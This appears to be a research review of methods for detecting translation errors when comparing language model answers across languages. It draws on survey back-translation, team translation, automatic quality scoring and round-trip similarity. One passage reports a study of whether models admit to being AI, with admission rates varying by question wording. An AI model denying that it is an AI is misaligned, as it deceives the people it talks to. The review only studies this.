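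Hallucination detectors trained on English can work less well in other languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On factual questions, the average AUROC of probes trained only on English was 20% to 38% lower in the other languages. For questions about capitals, it fell from about 0.80 in English to roughly 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing.

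Adding training examples in the other languages solved most of this problem. With Bengali examples in its training data, one kind of probe had an average AUROC on capitals only 6% lower in Bengali than in English, while the models' accuracy was 64% lower. The 6% figure somewhat understates the probe's loss, because chance level for AUROC is 0.5 rather than zero. Measured from 0.5, the loss was about 16%. These probes also outperformed semantic entropy and another method based on repeated samples.

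How well a detector transfers between languages depends on the model as well as the language. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on English or Arabic and tested them on the other language, using questions designed to attract common misconceptions. When detectors trained on English were tested on Arabic, the AUROC was 0.78 for Phi-4-mini but 0.43 for Silma, a model optimised for Arabic. A detector trained on Silma's Arabic answers scored 0.79. Each test used only about 190 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Phi-4-mini and Silma is large.

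None of these three studies separates errors that a model repeats across languages from its other errors. They show how well a detector works in a new language. Only Tan's results, which come from repeated samples, are relevant to errors that a model makes consistently. The detectors also need access to the model's activations, so people who use a commercial model through its provider can't use them.

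### Asking a different model

Checking answers against a second model requires no such access, and that model may not have learned the same mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares the meaning of one model's answers with those of similarly sized models from other companies. It subtracts the model's disagreement with itself from its disagreement with the others, so random variation doesn't count twice. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most self-consistent, this measure was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It separated right from wrong answers less well when a model already disagreed with itself, so it is most useful for catching errors that a model repeats consistently.

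The method works best when a question has one right answer. According to MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, an account from the researchers' own university, it may underperform on more open-ended tasks. On such tasks, two models can give different answers without either being wrong, and so can one model answering in two languages.

Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, a second model will become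 a less independent check as models improve.

Tan and colleagues got a more encouraging result, with other models repeating only 5% to 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. The results differ partly because the teams counted differently. Kim's team looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan's team included those the second model got right, and counted a match only if the second model made the same error in every sample. Free-form questions also have no list of plausible wrong options. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93, and models from a different family helped more than models from the same one.

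A second model's answer may still be more independent than the same model's answer in a second language. In Du's experiment, when Qwen3.6-27B was wrong in both Chinese and English, it gave the same wrong answer 63% of the time, although there were about 30 possible wrong answers. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the leaderboards. Testing several models in several languages on the same questions would give much better evidence.

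Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote probably account for some of that gap, but the paper attributes it to shared errors and recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources, which are usually available in law.

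## How do survey researchers check that a translated question still asks the same thing?

Suppose an international survey finds that Germans trust the police less than Britons do. Germans may really be less trusting, or the German wording may require more trust for the same answer. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for more than fifty years. They check the wording of translations and also look in people's answers for signs of a faulty translation.

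### Translating there and back

Back-translation is the best-known check on wording. Someone who hasn't seen the original version translates the translated questionnaire into the original language, and researchers compare the two texts. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, tested the method with 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam and recommended roughly this procedure:

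1. Write an original version that should be easy to translate, with simple sentences, nouns instead of pronouns, and no metaphors.
2. Have one bilingual person translate it and another translate the result back.
3. Have other people compare the versions and note every difference in meaning.
4. Correct the errors and repeat, changing the original version as well as the translation where necessary.
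5. Try out the translation on people who speak the language.
6. Give bilingual people the original, the translation or a mixture of the two, and check that their answers are similar.

Researchers call revising the original version "decentering". For example, some languages have no general word for "uncle", only separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. A translator of "Do you live with an uncle?" would have to pick one, but the question can be revised to "Do you live with a brother of your mother or father?", which works in both kinds of language. When Brislin's team translated a 33-item personality questionnaire into Chamorro, a language of Guam, the work took three rounds and more than 200 hours, and they revised the English after each of the first two rounds.

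### When the comparison misleads

A back-translation can match the original even though the translation is wrong. A translator might turn "I often feel blue" into "Ich bin oft blau", which means "I am often drunk". A skilled back-translator may recognise the English idiom behind it and write "I often feel blue", so the two English texts match even though German respondents are answering a question about alcohol.

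Brislin recognised this danger, and his results gave some reason to worry about it. The number of errors in a back-translation correlated at 0.58 with the number that bilingual raters found in the translation itself, but at −0.02 with the number of mistakes readers made when answering questions about the translated text. Brislin suggested that those questions may have been so easy that they could not distinguish good translations from bad ones.

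Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give three examples from a German questionnaire.

| Original version | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | Election campaigning | Found a real error |
| I have felt downhearted and depressed | I've felt low and depressed | Missed a real error |
| A club, society or an association | An association, a collective or a federation | False alarm |

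In the second example, the German translation used "depressiv", which suggests clinical depression more strongly than the English does. "Depressed" covers both the clinical and the everyday meaning, so the difference disappeared in the back-translation. In the third example, the German was fine, and the back-translator had chosen different English words.

These examples come from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, which Behr (2017) used to test back-translation in *Assessing the use of back translation*. When additional people repeated the comparison between the original and the back-translation, they didn't consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the translation itself, which showed that back-translation had found some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

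Back-translation also tends to reward literal translations, which often produce questions that work differently in the new language, according to cApStAn's *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*. Translating back into English also loses the distinction between a formal and an informal "you". cApStAn sells a competing service, checking survey translations, but anyone can verify these faults.

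Back-translation still has defenders, particularly in medicine. The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer, which produces quality-of-life questionnaires for patients, uses it to check that each question expresses the intended concept. *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* acknowledges the method's difficulties but describes it as a standard step. Back-translation is useful because the people who know what a question should measure often can't read the language it has been translated into. It can help them find queries to raise with the translator, but a back-translation that matches the original doesn't prove that the translated question asks the same thing.

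### Translating as a team

The main alternative is TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Its developers designed it for the European Social Survey, which requires a translation into every language that at least 5% of a country's population speak as their first language, according to the European Social Survey's *Translation* page. Dorer (2022), in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, sets out the procedure:

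1. **Translation:** At least two translators work from English into their mother tongue, preferably each translating the whole questionnaire independently.
2. **Review:** The translators meet a reviewer who knows questionnaire design, discuss every question and agree on a version.
3. **Adjudication:** Someone who knows the subject, the survey and both languages settles any remaining disputes.
4. **Pretesting:** The team tries out the questionnaire before the survey begins.
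5. **Documentation:** The team records problems and decisions throughout.

The translators are likely to differ where the original is ambiguous or hard to translate, so comparing their independent drafts reveals those places. The team discusses the text that respondents will read, rather than a translation back into the original language, so a German speaker can point out that "blau" means drunk. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, a widely used handbook, now recommend team translation instead of back-translation.

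The European Social Survey also uses a form of decentering. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how two teams translated a draft questionnaire to find problems while the English could still be changed. Their comments ranged from grammar to cultural differences, and some led to changes in the final English version.

Experts favour TRAPD mainly on the basis of argument and experience. Behr and Hanke noted in 2019 that there was little experimental evidence about translation procedures, and proposed an experiment. They cite two others, both on health questionnaires. Hagell and colleagues (2010) compared methods of translating an arthritis questionnaire into Swedish. Epstein and colleagues (2015) found that an expert committee added value to a translation, but back-translation did not.

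In a more recent experiment, Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*) had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate an English questionnaire into German, then gave each version to about 250 people. The average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially. Chance alone would often produce differences of 0.1 standard deviations between groups of this size, but seldom more than about 0.18.

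Some of the translators corrected a machine translation instead of starting from scratch. Their versions varied less and gave results closer to those of the official translation. But any machine errors they missed could bias the answers systematically. Agreement between translations is therefore weaker evidence of quality if they all started from the same machine translation.

### Language models on the team

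Language models could help with several stages of TRAPD. In *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, Metheney and Yehle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name up to five difficulties in translating each of 282 survey questions, to find problems before translation begins. The models gave useful warnings about sensitive subjects, levels of formality and concepts that don't exist in the other culture.

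In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) compared translations by GPT-4o mini and a human team on 26 deliberately difficult items. Five German-speaking specialists generally preferred the human versions, but they were unanimous on only five items and judged the model's version better on five others. Their agreement score was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas take this low agreement as a sign that most of the model's translations were close to human quality, but it could also mean that the specialists had different tastes or standards.

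In one error that would be easy to overlook, the model translated "extremely important" as "extrem wichtig", where the human team chose "äußerst wichtig". According to Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, "extrem" often suggests something radical or excessive, so respondents might be less willing to choose it. Such an error changes the answer scale even though the question itself is translated correctly.

*Can Generative AI Enhance Spanish Questionnaire Translation Review* (Goerman, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026), a US Census Bureau study, tested a model as a reviewer by comparing GPT-5-mini's recommendations with those of bilingual experts on parts of two Spanish questionnaires. In the 60 cases where both made a recommendation, they fully agreed once and partly agreed 15 times. In another 69 cases, only one side made a recommendation. The researchers haven't yet evaluated the quality of the model's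 suggestions, so it isn't known whether it found problems that the experts missed or raised false alarms. Human reviewers also agree only partly with each other. In Brislin's study, two people comparing the same texts agreed on 51% to 64% of the errors.

### Looking for bad translations in the answers

Even a careful team can miss a fault, so researchers also look at the answers. Measurement invariance means that equal scores in different groups or languages reflect the same underlying attribute. To test for it, researchers ask several questions about one attribute, such as trust in public institutions, and assume that each person's answer to each question follows a simple equation:

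answer = intercept + loading × attribute + noise

The loading is how much the answer changes with the person's level of trust. The intercept is how high answers to that question tend to be among people with the same level of trust. Researchers then test how much of the equation is the same in every language.

| Level of invariance | What must be the same | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
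| Configural | Which questions measure which attribute | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How trust relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of trust |

Suppose British and German respondents are equally trusting and would average 5 out of 10 on each of four questions. A translator words the German question about the police too strongly, which lowers its average answer by 0.8. The German average over the four questions falls to 4.8, and Germans appear slightly less trusting. A test of scalar invariance can detect the problem because the answers to the other three questions haven't changed.

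Researchers usually fit the equation several times, each time forcing more of it to be the same in every language, and check how much worse it fits the answers. If it fits badly only because of the police question, they can drop that question or let its intercept differ between languages. Psychologists call this problem differential item functioning, which means that people with the same level of an attribute answer a question differently depending on their group. The statistics don't identify the cause, which may be a faulty translation or Germans' different experiences with the police.

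The method also cannot detect a translation effect that shifts the answers to every question equally. If the translation lowered the answers to all four questions by 0.8, perhaps because "extrem" appeared at the end of every scale, no analysis of those four questions alone could distinguish that effect from a real difference in trust.

Anchoring vignettes are designed to show whether respondents in different languages use a rating scale the same way. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale they use for themselves. If German respondents give lower ratings to both themselves and the imaginary people, the scale is probably the cause. Researchers can then record whether each respondent's own rating is below, equal to or above their rating of each vignette, instead of using the number. One vignette gives three possible positions, and five give eleven if respondents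 put the vignettes in the expected order.

King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in getting their government to address issues that interest them. In the raw answers, people in China reported having more say than people in Mexico. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, with around 40% of the Chinese respondents placing themselves below the imaginary person who had the least say. The correction works only if people apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes and everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, so the vignettes need good translations too.

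### Asking the same people in two languages

German and British respondents differ in much more than language. Researchers can remove most of the other differences by recruiting bilingual people and randomly assigning each person a language. Brislin did this with 80 speakers of English and Chamorro. A quarter answered a personality questionnaire in English, a quarter answered in Chamorro, and the rest switched languages with each question.

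The average scores were 14.5 in English and 14.2 in Chamorro. Brislin also measured how closely people's scores on the odd-numbered questions tracked their scores on the even-numbered ones. This measure of reliability was 0.85 when every question was in English and 0.90 when every question was in Chamorro. When the two halves were in different languages, it was 0.83 and 0.86, so people seemed almost as consistent across languages as within one. But each group had only 20 people, so the true difference between the English and Chamorro averages could have been about three points in either direction.

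Larger studies have found that language can affect attitudes. Harzing (2005) gave a questionnaire to 3,419 students in 24 countries, half in English and half in their native language. Answers about cultural values, choice of courses and the ideal job differed considerably less between countries when the questionnaire was in English. Harzing attributes this to people adjusting their answers towards the norms they associate with English. Faulty translations could also have contributed, since they can create differences between countries that disappear when everyone reads the same English text.

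Political surveys often find differences between people interviewed in different languages, as Lee and Pérez (2014) did for Latinos interviewed in English and Spanish in the United States. But respondents usually choose the language, and those who choose Spanish may differ from those who choose English in ways the researchers haven't measured. Pérez and Tavits (2017) avoided this problem by randomly assigning bilingual people in Estonia to interviews in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian were more supportive of policies with long-term benefits. Pérez and Tavits attribute this to grammar, because Estonian doesn't require a future tense and Russian does. However, each language may also remind people of a different community and its politics, so the experiment is stronger evidence that language changed the answers than that grammar was the reason.

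The foreign-language effect is a change in people's judgements when they use a language they learned later in life. Costa and colleagues (2014) studied it with two moral dilemmas in which one person's death would save five. Saving the five means pushing a man in front of a trolley in the footbridge dilemma, and diverting the trolley onto a track where one man is standing in the switch dilemma. One experiment involved 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language. The table shows how many chose to sacrifice one person.

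| Dilemma | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 18% | 44% |
| Switch | 81% | 80% |

Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. If people who struggled with the language had guessed, answers to both dilemmas should have moved towards 50%, but answers to the switch dilemma barely changed. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language reduces the emotional response to pushing someone. But Białek and colleagues (2019) found that people using a foreign language were less sensitive both to moral rules and to the consequences of an action. A meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021) found evidence for the effect, but its average size was much smaller than in Costa's footbridge result.

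These experiments provide a rough human baseline for inconsistency. Each person saw a dilemma in only one language, so the researchers never saw anyone change their answer. But a gap of 26 percentage points, if accurate, means that at least 26% of people would have answered differently in the other language. Moore and colleagues assume that a person fluent in several languages would answer translations of a question similarly. That assumption is therefore reasonable for Brislin's questionnaire, but less so for an emotional dilemma in a language learned at school. A model that changes its answer to the footbridge dilemma between languages isn't necessarily less consistent than people.

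### Testing a model instead of a person

A team can check the wording of a translated question for a model much as it would for a survey, because the check concerns the text rather than whoever answers it. Automatic scoring may reduce the work, but it has to detect errors as subtle as "extrem".

Bilingual experiments are much easier to run with a model than with people. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in two languages, in separate conversations so that it can't see its earlier answer. With 1,000 answers in each language, the margin of error for the difference between two percentages is at most about four points.

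Interpreting the answers is harder, however. Brislin assumed that bilingual people have the same attitudes in both languages, so a difference in their answers pointed to a faulty translation. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's answers depend on language has to assume instead that the translation is sound. The researcher can't test both assumptions with the same set of answers, however large.

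Tests of measurement invariance can't be applied directly to a language model. In a survey, people who trust the courts also tend to trust the police, and researchers estimate the loadings from such patterns. Repeated answers from one model can't replace answers from different people. If the model answers each question in a separate conversation, the random variation in its answers about the courts is unrelated to the variation in its answers about the police, so there is no pattern to analyse. Asking all the questions in one conversation would create a pattern, but partly because earlier answers influence later ones. Using many different models as respondents would be closer to a survey, although they are fewer and less independent than people. Researchers can still compare a model's answers question by question. If its answers to nine questions on a subject are the same in two languages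 but its answers to the tenth differ, the translation of the tenth should be checked again.

Vignettes are easier to use with language models. A model can rate the same imaginary people in each language, which would show whether a translated scale has shifted. This helps only with rating scales, and it assumes that the model applies the scale the same way to the vignettes and to the question of interest.

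Comparing several translations into one language is expensive with people, since Tsai and colleagues needed about 8,000 responses for their 32 versions, but it costs little with a model. The comparison is important because wording can affect answers more than language does. *REALITYTEST* (2026) tested whether models admit to being AI, using questions written by fluent speakers of five languages. For direct questions in text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation in whether models admitted it, while language accounted for no more than 3%. The figure for language reflects average differences between languages, so language could have larger effects on particular questions. Still, if a model's answers to two good German translations differ as much as its answers in German and English, the researcher has no reason to attribute the difference between German and English to language.

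## Can automatic scoring tell a bad translation from a real disagreement?

A team of translators can review sixty survey questions, but not thousands in a dozen languages. Researchers who test models on that scale usually have a program score the translations. These scores are good at detecting gross errors but much worse at detecting a single wrong word, which can be enough to change a model's answer.

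### Predicting a human rating

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a human reference translation. COMETKiwi, a widely used model from 2022, takes the original and the translation together and returns one number, normally between 0 and 1. It was trained on translations that people had rated from 0 to 100, with the ratings adjusted for how strict each rater was. Its score therefore predicts how highly people would rate a translation, and a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance that the translation kept the meaning. Because the ratings reflect overall quality, a clumsy but faithful translation can score lower than a fluent one that changes the question.

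Many newer scorers are general-purpose language models instructed to find errors. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, tests scorers against human ratings every year, and *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) gives results from the 2026 test. The measure for single segments (short stretches of text) belongs to a family discussed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). It takes two translations of the same text and compares the gap between their human ratings with the gap between their automatic scores. The result is a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

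| Scorer | Uses a reference translation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with Tencent's instructions | No | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.610 |
| chrF, which counts shared strings of letters | Yes | 0.601 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.426 |

Based on the squared correlations, COMETKiwi accounts for about 18% of the variation in human ratings, and the best language model accounts for about 55%. The language models' lead is recent. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that older metrics with a reference translation did better on single segments.

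These correlations may not hold for survey questions. WMT (2026) focuses on judging translations in the context of a document or a long passage, whereas a survey question is often one sentence with no context. The measure is also based on how well a scorer ranks two translations of the same text, but a researcher with one translation needs to know whether it is good enough.

Human ratings aren't a very consistent standard either. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators rate 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of a translation's ten ratings averaged 15.6 points. Across ten runs of the team's automatic scorer, the average was only 3.3 points, but those were repeated ratings from one scorer rather than ratings from ten different people, and a scorer can be consistently wrong.

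Asking a scorer to mark specific errors is closer to what a researcher needs. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark the errors in 225 machine-translated exam items in nine languages. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the marked passages, and xCOMET-XXL, a specialised scorer, found 32%. GPT-5.2's F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Each language had only one translator and 25 items, so some of that range reflects chance and how each translator marks errors.

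Using two scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *MTQE.en-he* (2026), a study of English–Hebrew translation, COMETKiwi's scores correlated at 0.64 with those of TransQuest, another specialised scorer, and at 0.46 with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's scores with and without detailed guidelines correlated at 0.99, so a second prompt for the same model added almost no information.

### There and back by machine

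Round-trip scoring automates back-translation. A program translates the text into another language and back, then measures how similar the result is to the original. Some measures count shared words or phrases. Others represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Automatic scoring is good at finding gross errors. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, checked 228 items from the Chinese version of MMLU that OpenAI released. Two of them were entirely different questions in Chinese and English. Their back-translations both scored below 0.05 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, while the average item scored 0.57.

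For subtler errors, automatic scoring has the same weakness as human back-translation, because one score reflects errors in both the translation and the back-translation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translated questions are faulty. If translating them back hides 20 of those faults and introduces errors into 5% of the 950 sound questions, about 78 back-translations will differ in meaning from the original. Only 30 of those will come from faulty questions, and the other 20 faulty questions will go undetected.

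Translating a test item back into English can hide a translation error, as one published example shows. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used Google Translate to put 144 English scenarios into seven languages. One scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of a country "without power". The Chinese version uses 权力, which means power in the sense of authority. A program translating this back into English could easily write "without power", which matches the original.

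A low score can also mean that the original was ambiguous. "She saw the child with a telescope" doesn't specify who had the telescope, and translators into some languages have to choose one reading. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024) compared sentences with their back-translations to detect ambiguity. When the original is ambiguous, the remedy is to rewrite it, as survey researchers do.

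### Asking both texts the same questions

Question-answering checks are meant to detect changes in a text's claims. Ki, Duh and Carpuat introduced one such check, AskQE, in 2025 for people who can't read the target language. A language model writes questions about the original text, then answers them once from the original and once from a back-translation. A program compares the two sets of answers.

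If a translation of "The government should not be allowed to read private messages without consent" loses the "not", only one of the statement's twelve words has changed. But the answer to "Should the government be allowed to read private messages without consent?" changes from no to yes, so the error is much easier to see in the answer than in the wording.

This check still depends on a back-translation, so it would probably miss the Chinese "power" error. It also finds only errors that the questions cover, and a survey question such as "How much do you trust the police?" contains few claims to ask about. A multilingual model could answer from the translation directly, but then a different answer might come from the model's understanding of the language rather than from the translation.

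### High similarity, different question

ROUGE-1, a common measure of word overlap, can stay high even when the meaning is reversed. If the twelve-word statement about private messages loses "not", the two versions still share eleven words and score 22/23, or 0.96. Changing "should" to "must" gives 11/12, or 0.92. The Spanish translations in Samway's study, sound and unsound together, averaged 0.83, mostly because a round trip replaces words with synonyms. A cutoff strict enough to catch the missing "not" would therefore reject most good translations.

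Comparing embeddings can miss the same kind of error. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 requests for advice from English into 12 languages. One was "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?" A program produced 32 Korean translations of it, translated each back into English four times and kept the five with the highest average similarity. The fourth was sound and scored 0.931. The fifth scored 0.929, even though it leaves out "ask" and means roughly "How will my parents respect my privacy?"

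The program then chose the version, out of the five, whose back-translations varied least. It chose a sound one, but the faulty version had the second-lowest variation. Stable back-translations show that translating back gives predictable results, which is no evidence that the forward translation was correct.

A single error is harder to detect in a long text. In the hurricane scenario, the government argues that close monitoring "deters criminal activity". The Romanian version has "determină activitatea infracțională", which means that monitoring determines or causes criminal activity, so the government's justification becomes an argument against its own policy. The average similarity for Romanian was 0.942 and no scenario scored below 0.814, so the summary scores do not reveal the error.

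Answer options need checking too. Thellmann and colleagues found a French exam item with the option "Wrong" translated as "Faux", which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. A model answered the English item correctly and the French one incorrectly. A mistranslated option on a survey scale can affect more answers because the same scale appears with many questions. Round-trip scoring would also miss subtler shifts, such as the one between "extremely important" and "extrem wichtig", because the German translates straight back into the original English.

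### How many disagreements come from translation?

Suppose 5% of questions are mistranslated, and the error changes the model's answer on 60% of them. Suppose also that the model's answers differ between languages on 8% of the correctly translated questions. Mistranslation then causes disagreement on 3% of all questions (0.05 × 0.60), and another 7.6% (0.95 × 0.08) show disagreement despite correct translation. Mistranslation therefore causes about 28% of the disagreements (3 / 10.6).

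In general, if m is the share of questions with a mistranslation, c is the share of those on which it changes the answer, and d is the rate of disagreement on sound questions:

translation's share = m × c / (m × c + (1 − m) × d)

| Questions mistranslated | Disagreements from translation | Disagreements on sound questions | Translation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 7.9% | 7% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 28% |
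| 10% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 45% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 57% |

When the share of mistranslated questions rises from 5% to 15%, the total rate of disagreement rises from 10.6% to 15.8%. A researcher who saw those totals for two languages might conclude that the model was less consistent in the second, although it behaves identically on correctly translated questions. Comparing two translations with each other also raises the error rate. If 5% of questions are mistranslated in German and a separate 5% in Korean, nearly 10% are mistranslated in at least one language, and these questions produce about 45% of the disagreements.

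The 60% figure is reasonable only for errors serious enough to change the question. Thellmann and colleagues found that translation errors of all kinds were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, so most errors probably don't change the answer. Counting every flaw would give a much higher rate of mistranslation. Tencent, for example, found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of an earlier model's translations of real-world material.

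Filtering out questions with low translation scores helps only modestly. Suppose a scorer removes 44% of the mistranslated questions, which is GPT-5.2's rate for finding marked errors, and 10% of the sound ones. Translation's share of the disagreements then falls from 28% to 20% if 5% of questions were mistranslated, and from 57% to 45% if 15% were. This assumes that the errors the scorer misses are no more likely to change an answer than those it catches. If it mainly misses errors that are likely to change answers, such as lost negations, the improvement will be smaller.

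Bilingual reviewers can estimate more directly what share of disagreements translation causes by checking a random sample of them. They should also check some questions with matching answers, since a translation fault in a question with differing answers didn't necessarily cause the difference. In the 5% example, they would find that translation faults caused 28% of the disagreements but appeared in only about 2% of the questions with matching answers. Similar fault rates in the two groups would suggest that translation wasn't causing the disagreements.

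### What recent audits do

Several recent studies of language models report round-trip scores as evidence that their translations are sound. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) used these scores to check a sample of debate prompts in six languages besides English. The table shows cosine similarities from that study, one by Won and Hu, and one by Samway's team.

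| Language | Requests for advice (mean) | Debate prompts (median) | Human rights scenarios (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.976 | not tested | 0.955 |
| Chinese | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Arabic | 0.917 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Korean | 0.879 | 0.970 | not tested |
| Lowest in the study | Japanese, 0.876 | Swahili, 0.917 | Zulu, 0.812 |

Korean ranks near the bottom in one study and second in another. The studies used different texts and translation systems, and not all of them used the same embeddings, so a cutoff of 0.95 isn't equally strict in each.

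Won and Hu made the most active use of the scores. They compared advice that models wrote in another language with advice that the models wrote in English while posing as native speakers of that language. They then repeated the main analysis using only questions with an average similarity of at least 0.95, which left 139 of the 600 questions in Japanese and 463 in Spanish. The difference kept the same direction in 59 of 60 style comparisons, and the models' choice between confronting someone and taking a less direct approach also shifted the same way in all 12 languages.

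This is good evidence that low-scoring translations didn't create the overall pattern. The cutoff would have rejected the faulty Korean question, but also the sound one that scored 0.931. Questions that pass the cutoff after being translated into Japanese and back are probably simpler than the rest, so the filtered Japanese and Spanish results no longer cover the same questions. Checking only that a difference keeps the same direction is also a lenient test. If faulty translations were contributing to the difference, it should shrink as the cutoff rises, so reporting its size at several cutoffs would be more informative.

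The translations had also been chosen partly by these scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among candidates. Picking from 32 candidates by round-trip similarity creates the same problem, because some of the chosen translations will be ones the measure happens to overrate.

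Saeed and colleagues report that every language's median score exceeded their threshold of 0.90, but individual prompts could still fall below it. Swahili had a median of 0.917, and the middle half of its scores spanned 0.047. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 30% of the sampled Swahili prompts fell below the threshold. Nigerian Pidgin had the highest median, 0.995, which the researchers attribute to its closeness to English, but a question left untranslated would get a perfect score.

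In that study, GPT-4o translated the prompts, translated the sample back, was one of the four models tested and was one of the three judges that classified the responses. If it misunderstands a Swahili word, it could use the word wrongly in a prompt and then make the same mistake when translating back, so the score would not reveal the error. When tested, it might also respond to the intended question while the other models respond to what the Swahili says. GPT-4o would then look more consistent across languages than the other models because of its own mistake.

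Samway's team reported ROUGE-1 scores as well as similarity. Zulu averaged 0.578, with a minimum of 0.195, and the team advises extra caution with the Zulu results. It isn't clear from the scores whether Google Translate had more trouble translating into Zulu or out of it. Only errors in translating into Zulu could have affected the tested models' answers, because the models were given only the Zulu text.

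The two measures can also contradict each other. One Russian scenario had a similarity of only 0.144, although no Russian scenario had a ROUGE-1 below 0.656. Its back-translation shared at least about two thirds of its words with the original, so such a low similarity is hard to believe. Someone needs to read that scenario, because the problem can't be seen in the average of 0.922.

A program also translated the models' answers into English for a judge to rate, which could change the ratings even if the questions had been translated perfectly. When the researchers had a judge rate some answers in both the original language and English, the English versions of Zulu answers seemed more supportive of restricting rights, and the ratings were more extreme.

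### What a round trip can estimate

Lin and colleagues set out the limits of back-translation more formally while studying a related problem. Translated exams may inflate a model's score because traces of the English wording give clues to the answer. They divide the effect of translation on a score into two parts:

score on the translated exam − score on a naturally written version = clue effect + meaning errors

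The clue effect is called the "translation tax". Neither part can be measured directly because the naturally written version doesn't exist. One possible way to estimate the tax is to give a model the original English exam and a version translated into Chinese and back into English, then subtract the second score from the first. This assumes that the round trip removes the clues.

Lin and colleagues give three reasons why this may fail:

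1. The return trip introduces errors of meaning, which also lower the score.
2. It can produce correct but unnatural English, which may be harder for the model regardless of any clues.
3. Some subjects are harder to translate back than to translate out, so the error varies with the content.

They therefore treat the estimate as a noisy upper bound on the clue effect. Even that bound holds only if round-trip translation makes questions harder on balance. If it sometimes simplifies the wording or repairs a flaw, the estimate could be too low.

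Across three OpenAI models and two exams, the estimate was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often failed to give a readable answer, the estimate was 1.5 points and its interval included zero.

Results on individual questions changed much more than these averages suggest. Of the 209 MMLU questions, GPT-4o-mini got 11 right only in the original and 10 right only in the round-trip version, so its score barely moved even though 10% of its results changed. For GPT-4o, 7% changed. All of these questions had passed a check that required a BLEU score of at least 0.30. Both versions were in English, so the changes came from the round trip or from ordinary variation between runs.

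Lin and colleagues also tried to keep the content the same. DeepSeek's model rewrote 119 translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese, and GPT-4o checked that the meaning and answer were unchanged. Excluding one model with unreadable answers, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions classed as having many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those with few. However, the researchers had sorted the questions by earlier results. At least one model had got each question in the first group right in English and wrong in Chinese, and the same models had got those in the second group right in both. Even if the rewriting did nothing, scores in the first group would tend to rise on a second attempt, while those models' scores in the second could only stay level or fall.

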